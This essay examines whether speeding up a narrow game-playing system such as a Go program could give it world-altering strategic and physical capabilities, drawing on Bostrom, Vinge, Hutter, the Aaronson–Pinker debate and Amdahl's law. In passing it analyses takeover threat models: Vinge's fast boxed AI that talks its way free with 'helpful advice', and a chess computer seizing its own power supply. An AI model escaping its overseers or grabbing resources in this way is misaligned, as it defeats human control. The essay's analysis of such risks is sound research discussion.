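# Whether a superhuman game-playing system could gain world-altering capabilities through speed alone

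## The question and its terms

Computer programs have played chess and Go better than any human for years, but they do nothing outside their games. Several well-known arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) nevertheless start from such a program. In these arguments, its designers give it the goal of winning, it grows more capable, and it eventually takes over the world's resources because they help it win. This report examines one step in that reasoning, whether making a game-playing program faster, and changing nothing else, could give it the capacity to reorganise the world.

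In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) ask why DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero pose no existential risk, meaning no threat to the survival of the human species. Writers on AI risk often treat intelligence as the ability to find good means to a given goal. By that standard, the programs already outdo every human in their own field, since each has a goal, a formal description of its surroundings and a method for finding very good moves. Müller and Cannon consider two answers. The programs may simply need more of the ability they already have, or that ability may be too specific to one domain, in which case more of it would only produce a better player. They point out that a chess program has no information about the rest of the world, not even what the chess pieces look like, and it is hard to see how it would act outside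 the game.

A faster computer only lets a program run more steps of the calculation it was already doing. If a Go program is harmless only because it has too little of its existing ability, then a fast enough Go program should stop being harmless. If it is harmless because its domain is limited to Go, extra speed will not change that, and whatever makes an AI system dangerous has to be something other than speed.

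### Go and the programs that play it

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board of 19 by 19 lines. Stones do not move once placed, but a player who completely surrounds a group of enemy stones captures it and removes it from the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black plays first, and White receives about 7.5 points in compensation. Both players can see the whole board, and chance plays no part. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes Go as having deterministic rules and a single win-or-lose reward at the end.

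Computers took much longer to master Go than chess, despite Go's simple rules, partly because the board allows so many positions. There are about 10¹⁷⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, according to Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*. No machine can examine more than a tiny fraction of them, so a program has to judge unfinished positions, which is especially hard in Go. A chess program can estimate roughly who is ahead by counting pieces, but Go stones are all the same, and each one's worth depends on everything around it. In an August 2026 interview with Frank Lantz, the Go teacher Nate Morse said that a top program's real advantage is its judgment of whole positions, rather than calculating further ahead, as most people assume. In his view, the best human reads out sequences of moves about as well as a top program does.

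The history of Go programs fits that account. *Learning to Play* (2026) sorts them into three generations. Programs such as GNU Go, which used rules of thumb written by programmers, reached the level of a middling amateur. MoGo and Crazy Stone, which sampled large numbers of possible continuations, became strong amateurs. The AlphaGo programs, which combined sampling with neural networks (mathematical functions with many numbers that a computer adjusts during training), surpassed the best humans. Each step up came with a change of method, but computers also got faster over the same period, so the sequence alone doesn't show how much speed contributed.

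IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. No Go program then came near a professional, and even later ones needed a head start of four or five stones to beat players of the top rank, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. AlphaGo won its first even match against a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one, a decade earlier than many experts had thought possible. Two successors followed in 2017. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games, and AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

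By late 2026, machines' lead over humans extends to games with hidden information. A program called Ataraxos has beaten the four-time world champion of Stratego by fifteen games to one, with four draws, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). In Go, humans now need a handicap to compete. Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked player, beat the open-source program KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 with a head start of two stones, which Morse values at about 18 points. Professionals who take the same head start in casual games against another program, FineArt, lose roughly nine times in ten.

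### Narrow, general, superhuman, superintelligent

A narrow system performs well only at the task, or few tasks, it was built or trained for. A general system can learn and perform well at many different tasks, including ones it wasn't built for. The difference is a matter of degree. AlphaZero, which plays three games, is slightly less narrow than AlphaGo, which plays one, but all three games are two-player board games with known rules and no hidden information. Large models such as Google's Gemini, which takes in text, sound, images, video and code, are much more general.

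A narrow system can still be important. DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the three-dimensional shapes of some 200 million proteins, and more than three million researchers use the results. Hassabis, who leads DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for that work, still describes the company's scientific models as "highly specialized" and looks to general systems for discoveries that depend on connecting different subjects.

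Superhuman means better than the best humans at a stated task, and the evidence for it is always a record in that task. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is unusually explicit about this. It makes a thorough case that its program is superhuman, but only at Generals.io, an online strategy game. The program came first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped its deployment, won 946 of 1,147 games and finished significantly ahead of each of the two strongest humans.

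Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, grades performance within a single domain from subhuman through weakly and strongly superhuman to optimal, meaning that nothing could do better. An optimal player of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) cannot beat a careful human, however fast it runs, because correct play on both sides ends in a draw. Programs for harder games are superhuman without being optimal. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reserves "perfect play" for choosing a best move in every legal position, and notes that a program of AlphaZero's type can win most of its games without playing perfectly. The chess program Stockfish is rated about 3700, against a human record of 2882, yet the forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a blocked position that is an obvious draw to a human but that Stockfish scores as a clear win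 for White.

Superintelligence is a much larger claim. In the 2014 book of that name, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains ...". Yorick Wilks (2019), discussing a similar definition in a lecture at Gresham College, explained that it has to mention many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. Without that condition, a pocket calculator would qualify. A Go program doesn't meet Bostrom's definition however strong it is, since getting better at Go doesn't improve its performance in other domains. Usage in the field is looser. Müller and Cannon themselves call AlphaGo "superintelligent", meaning that it is extremely good at reaching its given goal, though by Bostrom's definition it is only superhuman at Go.

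The looser usage encourages people to assume that a machine that beats everyone at Go must be clever in other ways too, because a human champion usually is. A viewpoint article in Communications of the ACM describes this mistake. Bostrom's definition rules out that inference, because a Go program would have to acquire a great many other abilities before the word applied. The definition does not settle whether speed could supply them, which depends on how such programs work.

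### What the program lacks, and what speed would change

Game scores do not measure the abilities needed to reorganise the world. Strategic capacity is the ability to form plans about people, institutions and resources that succeed against opposition. Physical capacity is the ability to bring about material changes, through machines or through people acting on the system's behalf. A system has world-altering capability if it has both at a scale that could reorganise whole societies. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay that predates the book, illustrates this scale. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to excel at planning, persuasion and manipulation, and to quickly develop technologies such as molecular manufacturing, new weapons and self-replicating space probes.

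It is possible to have either capacity without the other. A prisoner with a brilliant plan and no way to send a letter has strategy without reach. The automatic controller of a large dam has a great deal of reach but makes no plans about people. A Go program has neither. It outputs a point on the board, and something else has to put the stone there. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul in 2016, a member of DeepMind's team placed its stones by hand.

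"Through speed alone" means that the program stays the same while the computer running it gets faster. The program still takes in the rules and the position on the board, outputs legal moves, and has winning as its training objective. Only the number of calculations per second goes up. A program still in training would also get through more practice games in a day, but they would still be games of Go. Connecting the program to the internet, training it on text, giving it a larger neural network or rewarding it for something other than winning are different changes, and any of them might matter far more. Bostrom's essay similarly distinguishes processing speed from better architectures or learning algorithms, and suggests that the latter may count for more. The distinction is easy to miss in practice because AI companies usually use extra computing power for several of these things at once.

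In the deciding game of its match against Shin, KataGo had to make each move within 20 seconds, while Shin had five hours for the whole game, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). On a computer a thousand times as fast, KataGo could have done about five and a half hours' worth of its original calculation in every 20 seconds. This might well have changed its play. According to Morse, people who ran KataGo at home during the match, with more time and many more simulated continuations, got some different moves from it. The extra calculation still produced only moves. Morse also mentions that nothing in KataGo's input indicates that its opponent is human, and a faster processor would not add that information.

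### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who argue about fast game programs tend to treat three questions as one, although someone could consistently answer no to one of them and yes to the other two.

The Go program raises the question of whether speed makes a narrow system general. In Steve Omohundro's example, which Müller and Cannon examine, a chess computer starts with the goal of playing the best possible chess and ends up securing its own electricity supply. For this to happen, the computer must at some point start to take account of things that are not on the board. If speed alone is to explain the outcome, it must cause that change.

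A general system, in the sense used here, can do whatever a capable human mind can do, and the question is whether doing it a thousand or a million times faster would make the system dominant. It might gain an enormous lead over human institutions, or it might spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish, factories to deliver and people to decide. Even a convincing case for the enormous lead would not apply to a Go program, which lacks the abilities that speed would multiply.

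Müller and Cannon reject the standard argument for existential risk from AI, but they end by warning that highly capable goal-serving systems could cause very significant damage if people design or use them badly. Even a narrow system with no plan for the wider world could cause such damage if its owners connect it to something important, such as a financial market or a power grid, and it pursues a badly chosen objective there. Speed can make the damage worse, because the people in charge have less time to notice the error and shut the system off.

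## Superintelligence by speed, by numbers and by quality

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence sets a level of performance but leaves open how a system might reach it. His book describes three ways: a system could think as people do but much faster, combine a very large number of ordinary minds, or think better than any human can. A Go program would not become superintelligent just by running faster, but explaining why requires care because speed and quality of thought are harder to separate than they seem.

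### The three forms

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could get through a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. To such a mind the outside world would seem to run in slow motion. Bostrom imagines a friend dropping a teacup, which a mind running ten thousand times faster than normal would watch sinking towards the carpet for several hours. (A fall of one metre takes a little under half a second, so an hour and a quarter is nearer the mark.)

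The example starts from a whole human mind. An emulated person can already use language, understand other people and learn new subjects, and faster hardware speeds up all of these abilities. Running a Go program ten thousand times faster lets it play more Go in the same time but does not enable it to read the book.

Google DeepMind, which made AlphaGo, does not count it as a superintelligence either. The company's report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform, on virtually any task, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. As an additional requirement, the system should finish perhaps ten times sooner than the experts.

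A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains vastly exceeds that of any existing system. Companies and scientific communities are collectives that fall far short of this. Bostrom's extreme case is MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If a Newton or an Einstein appears once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 alive at the same time.

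How much numbers help is disputed. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable collective, because a collective has to divide up the task and spend effort on communication. One person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. The notes allow a possible exception for groups whose members bring different knowledge and approaches. One reader commented that Europe had Newton when its population was under 200 million, and that a far larger scientific community has not produced proportionally more scientists of his stature. Other readers replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. Whichever view is right, a million copies of the Go program could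 play a million games at once, or share the analysis of one position, but together they would cover no more domains than one copy does.

The third form, quality superintelligence, is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom admits that the idea is murky, since nobody has met a mind much cleverer than the cleverest humans, so he explains it by comparing humans with other animals. Other animals have no complex structured language, make and use few or no tools, plan only a short way ahead and reason very little in the abstract. Lack of computing power does not explain this, because elephant and whale brains probably have more of it than ours. He also points to people with congenital amusia, who cannot hum or recognise a simple tune although most of their other abilities are normal. Thinking faster would not help them, because they lack a particular mental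 mechanism. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above humans as humans are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) notes that an AI on deliberately limited hardware might think no faster than a person and still be qualitatively superintelligent.

### A dog's mind at high speed

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had used an animal to make a similar point two decades earlier. He made it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), while arguing that people could not safely keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asks the reader to imagine being a prisoner at home, with only limited data access to captors who think a million times more slowly. A year of thought for the prisoner would last about half a minute for the captors. Vinge has little doubt that prisoners in this position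 could, over years of their own time, devise "helpful advice" that led to their freedom.

Vinge calls this fast-thinking form of superintelligence weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would involve more than speeding up a human-equivalent mind. Vinge finds it hard to say what it would be like, but he asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

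Vinge does not answer the question, though he clearly expects the answer to be no. After a thousand years the dog might know an enormous amount about places, smells and the habits of the people around it. It would still have no language for forming general ideas or learning what others had worked out, and little ability to reason abstractly. A human could learn dozens of professions in that time, mostly from books and teachers, which the dog cannot use in that way. The dog would also have little to learn from, because events would reach it so slowly. At a thousand times normal speed, a two-second throw of a ball would last more than half an hour of the dog's time.

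The dog is only a thought experiment, and nobody knows exactly which additions to its brain would give it human insight. But the comparison favors the Go program, because a dog can already perceive the physical world, find its way around unfamiliar places and learn how to get what it wants from people. If speed cannot give a dog human insight, there is less reason to expect it to do so for a program that starts with far fewer abilities.

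Vinge then adds in an aside that the result might be different if the dog's mind "were cleverly rewired and *then* run at high speed". (The aside is missing from *Technological Singularity* (1993), another version of the essay.) He thereby concedes that speed could greatly help a mind with the right structure. But somebody clever would have to do the rewiring first, because the thousand fast years do not supply that structure.

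Learning complicates this a little, since experience changes a dog's brain and training changes a neural network. Vinge seems to mean a deeper change, one that alters what a mind can learn at all. For a Go program, that would take a new design, new data or a new objective. Vinge's concession about rewiring matters more for machines than for dogs, because engineers can rewire a program fairly easily and can use fast computers to help. The new abilities would then come from how the engineers used the speed.

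### Speeding up the agent, the environment or both

Vinge's contrast suggests that speed and intelligence are different things. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) examines that idea more closely. He describes a mind as an agent that interacts with an environment, and asks what happens when one or both run faster.

If two interacting systems speed up by the same factor, they behave towards each other exactly as before. The inhabitants of a simulated world would not notice if their whole world sped up, but if they could see ours, it would appear to slow down. Similarly, if a Go program plays a copy of itself and each side does a fixed amount of calculation per move, a computer twice as fast produces the same game in half the time.

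Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing down the agent. The agent receives more information for each action it takes, so it can make better-informed decisions if it has enough computing power to process that information. Hutter gives the example of someone held up by slow colleagues, who would get more done if they answered sooner. He expects the benefit to run out eventually, because an agent with limited computing power can use only so much information. There is little benefit in Go, because the whole position is always in view and a faster reply from the opponent adds no information.

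Running a Go program on a faster computer speeds up only the agent. Relative to the agent's thinking, information from outside arrives more slowly, so the agent has longer to think about each piece. Hutter calls this reflection a key aspect of intelligence and expects it to lead to better decisions. He suspects, though with less confidence, that there is a limit here too, on how much anyone can do with limited information.

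Go suits a fast agent unusually well because a program can work out more consequences from the rules and the position alone, without waiting for new information. Someone planning a company merger or a military campaign eventually needs facts that thinking cannot supply, such as what the other side has in its warehouses. Success with extra speed in Go is therefore a poor guide to what extra speed would do where information is scarce.

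Hutter accepts that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, but he does not conclude that speed and intelligence are separate. He also asks whether, of two programs that always give the same answers, the faster one is more intelligent. With unlimited time, nobody could tell them apart by their answers, but in a timed game of Go, the faster one could think further before each move and would probably play better.

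Many AI programs use anytime algorithms, which can give an answer whenever they are stopped and tend to give better ones the longer they run. Extra speed therefore directly improves their decisions. In simple, well-defined problems, usually of search or planning, some of these algorithms would reach the best possible answer with unlimited computing power. In more realistic and complex problems, which usually involve learning, they level off below the best. Hutter names one exception, AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need infinite computing power. He concludes that it is not easy to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

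A faster computer can therefore make a Go program better as well as quicker, but only at Go. Hutter finds the boundary between quicker and better hard to draw within a task, but it is much clearer between tasks. His example is Deep Blue, which might be the best chess player on Earth but "is unable to do anything ...".

### What each form could build

Bostrom suggests another route from speed to quality. He distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do with its existing abilities, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do after first building something more capable. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach. Speed helps most with long series of steps that must happen in order, while numbers help most with tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence is in a vague sense the most capable, since it could solve problems that the other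 two could not solve directly. All three have the same indirect reach, because each could in time develop the technology to create the others. For example, a fast enough emulation of a computer scientist could spend centuries of its own time designing a better kind of mind.

Bostrom's claim that the three forms of superintelligence have equal indirect reach is weaker than it sounds, because he says present-day humanity has the same indirect reach, assuming people will eventually create some form of superintelligence. A superintelligence would save time, since any of the three forms could create the others sooner than we could create the first.

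The claim also assumes that the system can do AI research. This is true of an emulated scientist, and it is true by definition in the best-known version of the argument, which the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good begins with a machine that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of these activities, he infers that the machine could design better machines. His inference doesn't apply to a machine that surpasses humans in only one activity, unless that activity is machine design.

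A Go program does not meet the premise at all. It only chooses points on a board, and AI research requires choosing questions, writing software, running experiments and working out why they failed. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with the Oxford philosopher, lists among common mistakes the beliefs that AI research is just programming or just hill-climbing (repeatedly making small changes and keeping those that raise a score). The order of steps that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) fits this, since he expected a general theory of problem solving to come first and machines that improve themselves only five to ten years later.

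AlphaGo Zero is not the counterexample it might seem to be. It taught itself to play Go from scratch, so in one sense it began beyond what Bostrom calls the "crossover", which *Superintelligence 6* explains as the point at which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions and no longer from other people's work on it. But DeepMind's engineers had written the procedure that turned its practice games into better play, and its growing skill at Go gave it no way to improve that procedure, so its indirect reach is no greater than its direct reach.

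Narrow systems can still help with AI research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical paper from August 2026, Ord mentions one that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly. Ord counts such cases as minor examples of partial automation. In each, people have to choose a suitable piece of the research, set up a system for it and put the result to use.

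### Successive doublings of speed

The most dramatic argument about speed depends on the same premise. Solomonoff published an early model of it in 1985, and Yudkowsky wrote a popular version in 1996, which Hutter quotes. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems as capable as humans take over the research behind the doubling. Two years later their speed has doubled, so they now do two years' worth of research in one year. The next doubling takes six months and the one after that three. The total time is

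2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and within those four years the speed passes every finite value. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

Ord reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec improved this model by showing that speeds do not have to double with each generation. It is enough for speed to grow as the square of the generation number, so that the second generation of computers is four times as fast as the first and the third is nine times as fast. Growth in direct proportion to the generation number, with the second twice as fast and the third three times, is not enough. The table shows these cases, assuming that the first generation takes two years, along with the case of a Go program that merely runs on the new computers.

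| Who designs the next computers | Designers' speed in each generation | Years each generation takes | Total for endlessly many generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, speed doubling | 1, 2, 4, 8 … | 2, 1, ½, ¼ … | 4 years |
| AI researchers, speed growing as a square | 1, 4, 9, 16 … | 2, ½, 2⁄9, ⅛ … | about 3.3 years |
| AI researchers, speed growing in a straight line | 1, 2, 3, 4 … | 2, 1, ⅔, ½ … | no finite total |
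| Human engineers, while a Go program runs on the computers | 1, 1, 1, 1 … | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | no finite total |

The third case involves no singularity but is still very fast, and would produce about 80 generations in the first ten years and more than 12,000 in the first twenty. In the last case, the Go program benefits from the doublings but doesn't contribute to them, so they never come any sooner. After twenty years it runs about a thousand times as fast as at the start, but it can still only play Go.

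Even for AI researchers, the four-year sum is an idealisation. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg (2018) judges present-day computing to be far from the physical limits on processing speed, so there seems to be plenty of room for faster machines. Ord questions how quickly each generation can follow the last. Chip-makers have needed increasing labour and capital to keep up the pace, and a new generation of chips takes time to produce. Ord proves that if the time for one round of improvement never falls below some minimum, there can be no singularity, however much each round adds, though growth could still outpace any exponential curve for a while.

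Ord also thinks that research could become dangerous without a singularity. If AI made AI research ten times faster and the pace then stayed there, each year would bring ten years of progress at the old rate. New capabilities could outpace safety research and society's ability to respond, and people would have less chance to learn from the failures of moderately powerful systems. This is a serious argument about speed alone, but it concerns the speed of a whole field of research.

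Ord also warns against reading too much into a sharp rise in a measure of ability, because the choice of scale can make the same progress look steady or explosive. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating system, which amounts to exponential growth in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A narrow measure can go to infinity while a broader one barely changes. Ord doubts, for instance, that a system with unlimited computing power would excel at every kind of intellectual task, especially where there is no clear way to score its answers.

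Go has a clear score, so someone could track the average number of moves a program makes between mistakes. As the program approached perfect play, that number would climb towards infinity, while the share of its moves that were correct might rise only from 99.9 per cent to 100. A perfect program would never choose a losing move from a winning position, but it would be no better than before at anything other than Go.

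## What speed does for a mind that is already general

Extra speed multiplies the abilities a system already has, so the best argument that speed matters starts with a system that has many. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson made that argument against the cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022).

### An Einstein a thousand times faster

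The two men were arguing about whether larger versions of language models such as GPT-3 would eventually do all the intellectual work that humans do. Pinker thought the question was confused. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. A basketball strategy that is clever under professional rules can be stupid under college rules. On this view, engineers will keep building better gadgets for particular jobs, but there is no single quantity called general intelligence that a machine could have more of.

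Aaronson admitted that he could not define superintelligence. As an example, he described a machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would say in a given situation but thinks a thousand times faster. Given everything Einstein knew about physics in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Einstein needed about a year for the first and ten more for the second, and a thousandth of those times is about nine hours and just under four days. In one year, the machine would think whatever Einstein would have thought in a thousand years at his peak.

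The example rests on the computational theory of mind, which implies that a detailed enough simulation of Einstein's neurons would think as he did. Aaronson's argument requires only that such a simulation be possible. Nobody has the necessary brain scan, and he does not expect anyone to build AI this way. If such a simulation can exist, he adds, it can also run a thousand times faster. He then includes fast versions of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, of Jane Austen and of Pinker himself, with thousands of copies, all able to talk to one another, so the example now combines speed with a large number of minds. Aaronson thinks these minds would soon be the predominant intellectual force on Earth and would leave people little to do except understand and carry out their ideas.

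Aaronson argues only that if most people would call such machines superintelligent, then the concept makes sense, and whether anyone can build them is a question for engineers. He allows that AI may so far have made no progress toward them. He also grants that the fast minds could do little in the physical world by themselves. The simulated Einstein could propose experiments to human physicists, but would have to wait "an excruciatingly long subjective time" for the results.

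### Pinker's objections

Pinker argues that brilliance comes from particular mechanisms that do particular things, and that running them faster does not turn them into different ones. Einstein was not brilliant at everything, and Pinker mentions his views on quantum physics and his advice in the early 1950s that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear attack unless it submitted to such a government. Pinker doubts that anyone would call a machine superintelligent for producing advice like this in seconds.

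Some of Aaronson's readers thought Pinker's objection missed the point. Mateus Araújo said that finding relativity in a couple of hours would be enough for him, and Joshua Zelinsky said that a machine could do great harm without understanding politics. That seems right as a defence of Aaronson's claim. But strategic capacity, as defined earlier, consists largely of plans about people and institutions, and Pinker thinks Einstein was weak in that area. Aaronson could add gifted politicians and generals to his simulated community, but they would already have their strategic skill, and the extra speed would only let them use it more often.

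Pinker also argues that speed does little for a search through possible theories, because their number grows exponentially with their complexity. If specifying a theory takes *n* yes-or-no choices, there are 2ⁿ theories to consider. A thousand is roughly 2¹⁰, so a machine that runs a thousand times faster can handle theories only ten choices longer in the same time. If the original machine could check every theory of 60 choices in a year, the fast one could check every theory of 70, but checking every theory of 300 would still take far too long. The same arithmetic makes universal search algorithms, which try every possible program, extremely slow. Pinker says science advances by looking in the tiny part of the space where true theories are likely to lie, which takes quality of thought.

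Aaronson calls this a "switcheroo". His machine simulates Einstein, so it is already as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through the space of theories before he speeds it up. Another reader, John Lawrence Aspden, objected that a search running a thousand times faster simply finishes a thousand times sooner. Both replies are correct, and they show that the value of speed depends heavily on the starting point. At that speed, a search that would take a gifted physicist 50 years takes 18 days, while a blind search that would have taken a trillion times the Sun's lifetime still takes a billion times its lifetime. Pinker's arithmetic fails against a fast Einstein but applies fully to a machine that has speed and no shortcuts. A Go program is such a machine outside Go, because its shortcuts work only on Go positions.

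Finally, theories need evidence. Physical processes limit how fast particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials produce data, which theorists also use to decide where to look next. "Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold," Pinker writes. Aaronson had already conceded much of this, so the disagreement is over how often good thinkers lack data. Relativity can serve as evidence for either side. Araújo argued that the physics behind special relativity was in place by 1862, so a superintelligence might have found the theory 43 years early without any new experiments. But astronomers needed a total solar eclipse to test general relativity's prediction about the bending of starlight, and they did so in 1919. The three and a half years between Einstein finishing the theory and that test would have felt like 3,500 years to a mind a thousand times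 faster.

Aaronson continued the argument in a second post, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, which included Pinker's comparison of superintelligence to superpowers. Pinker argued that although anyone can imagine Superman, there is no single physiology called "superpower" that athletes could reach by taking more steroids. Machines already fly, lift great weights and see with X-rays, but each uses its own technology. He added that asking for AlphaGo's IQ makes no sense. If high scores were enough for superintelligence, he said, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

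Aaronson answered Pinker that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have doubted, on the same grounds, that one device would ever play music, store books, carry messages and do difficult sums. Such devices now exist, so a bundle of unrelated abilities is not proof of fantasy. This is a good answer to Pinker, but it does not support the argument from speed alone. Computers have all these abilities because engineers designed them to run any program, whereas a mechanical adding machine could still only add, however fast it ran.

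### The mediocre scientist of 1910

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who took part in the emails that led to the debate, imagines speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 instead of Einstein. This man rejects relativity, atoms, the kinetic theory of heat and Darwinian evolution. Davis expects that, working a thousand times faster, he would produce thousands of mediocre papers and no great breakthroughs. Yet it seems wrong to say that Einstein was a thousand times more intelligent than this man, and the two might have scored about the same on an IQ test. Davis concludes that speed has little to do with genius. He accepts that a fast Einstein might have produced the papers of 1905 in a day and general relativity within a week, but he doubts that anyone can say how much more Einstein would have discovered.

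In the blog post *Einstein-Years*, the physicist Matt von Hippel suspects that even the greatest physicist would run out of productive ideas if given a thousand years. Nobody can test this, so he looks at the 76 years Einstein actually lived. Einstein produced the papers of 1905, general relativity and some challenges that deepened the understanding of quantum mechanics, but he also spent decades on a unified theory of physics that, as far as von Hippel knows, led nowhere. Von Hippel thinks Einstein's background, temperament and interests suited him to certain problems, and that what he learned from them, rather than his age, eventually drew him towards a theory that was never going to work.

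Aaronson had considered this possibility and called it "a radical, non-obvious position". One life is weak evidence, and a simulated Einstein with access to all of modern physics might have found a better path. But von Hippel does not think Aaronson's argument depends on this point. Physicists produced the Standard Model, the theory of the known elementary particles, within a century, even though Einstein alone might not have done so in that time. The argument would therefore still work with a simulated population of scientists in which new geniuses appeared over the years. Aaronson replied similarly to Davis, saying that Einstein may have been an unfortunate example if it suggested a lone genius.

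The change makes the case stronger, because different people get stuck in different places, but a fast simulated community would still need evidence. The physicists who built the Standard Model had decades of results from particle accelerators, and the simulated community would have to wait for the same machines.

Davis also objected that a great novel comes from a lifetime of experience, so running the Jane Austen of 1813 a second time would not necessarily produce *Emma*, let alone *War and Peace*. He added that if somebody recorded all of human history and played it a thousand times faster, everything would happen a thousand times sooner, and asked, "So what?" The speedup would make no difference to the people in the recording, as in Hutter's simulated world. In Aaronson's example, though, only some minds speed up, while their rivals, governments and laboratories carry on at the old pace.

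By the end of the exchange, Aaronson had decided that the debate depended on how much pure intellectual ability can shape the world. He hoped the others would accept a weaker claim, that civilisation was about to find out what happens when narrow problem-solving ability grows enormously while everything else stays roughly the same. The new thinking machines might change the world, or they might "churn uselessly for want of enough grist" from physical reality.

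### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

A formula from computer engineering puts numbers on the problem. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the parts of a program that cannot run in parallel limit what anyone gains by adding processors. The same reasoning applies to any job in which some steps get faster and others do not. Suppose that a project takes one unit of time, and that thinking accounts for a fraction *p* of it. If thinking becomes *s* times faster, it takes *p*/*s*, the remaining steps still take 1 − *p*, and the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

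S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of experiments. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in a little over three days, but the experiments would still take a year, so the whole project would go only about ten times faster.

| Share of the work that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking takes no time at all |
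|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 9.9 times | 500 times | 1,000 times |

Unless thinking is nearly the whole job, most of the benefit comes from the first increases in speed. If thinking makes up 90 per cent of the job, going from a thousand times faster to a million times faster raises the overall speedup from 9.9 to just under 10. These effects are still large. Ord's warning about AI research that runs ten times faster, for instance, requires no more than the speedup in the second row of the table.

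The formula also applies to a Go program. In a project that has nothing to do with Go, the program can do none of the work, so *p* is 0 and *S* is exactly 1, whatever the value of *s*.

The formula assumes that the slow steps stay as they are, but a capable mind could change them. It might choose better experiments, prepare the next one while the current one is running, or invent faster instruments. In the ten-year project, cutting the experiments from a year to six months would double the maximum gain from 10 to 20, which no further increase in thinking speed could do. The slow part can also grow. If ideas come a thousand times faster and each needs a test, the laboratory has far more to do.

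Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gave a longer list of limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Processes in the outside world take time, and a scientist's intelligence does not make cells or animals grow faster. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose between their many ideas. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very capable mind can predict them only a little better than people can. People impose limits through laws, habits and reluctance to change, and physics sets others that nobody can get round. Amodei expected intelligence to overcome some of these limits over time. He imagined millions of AI systems, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person, but predicted that AI would speed up progress in biology only about tenfold, compressing 50 to 100 years of it into five to ten. Amdahl's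 formula gives about the same gain if a tenth of the work cannot be hurried.

### Mathematics, where thinking is nearly all the work

Mathematicians don't need particle accelerators or clinical trials, so *p* should be close to 1 and fast minds should do especially well at mathematics. The results of 2026 support this, though they were due as much to numbers and quality as to speed.

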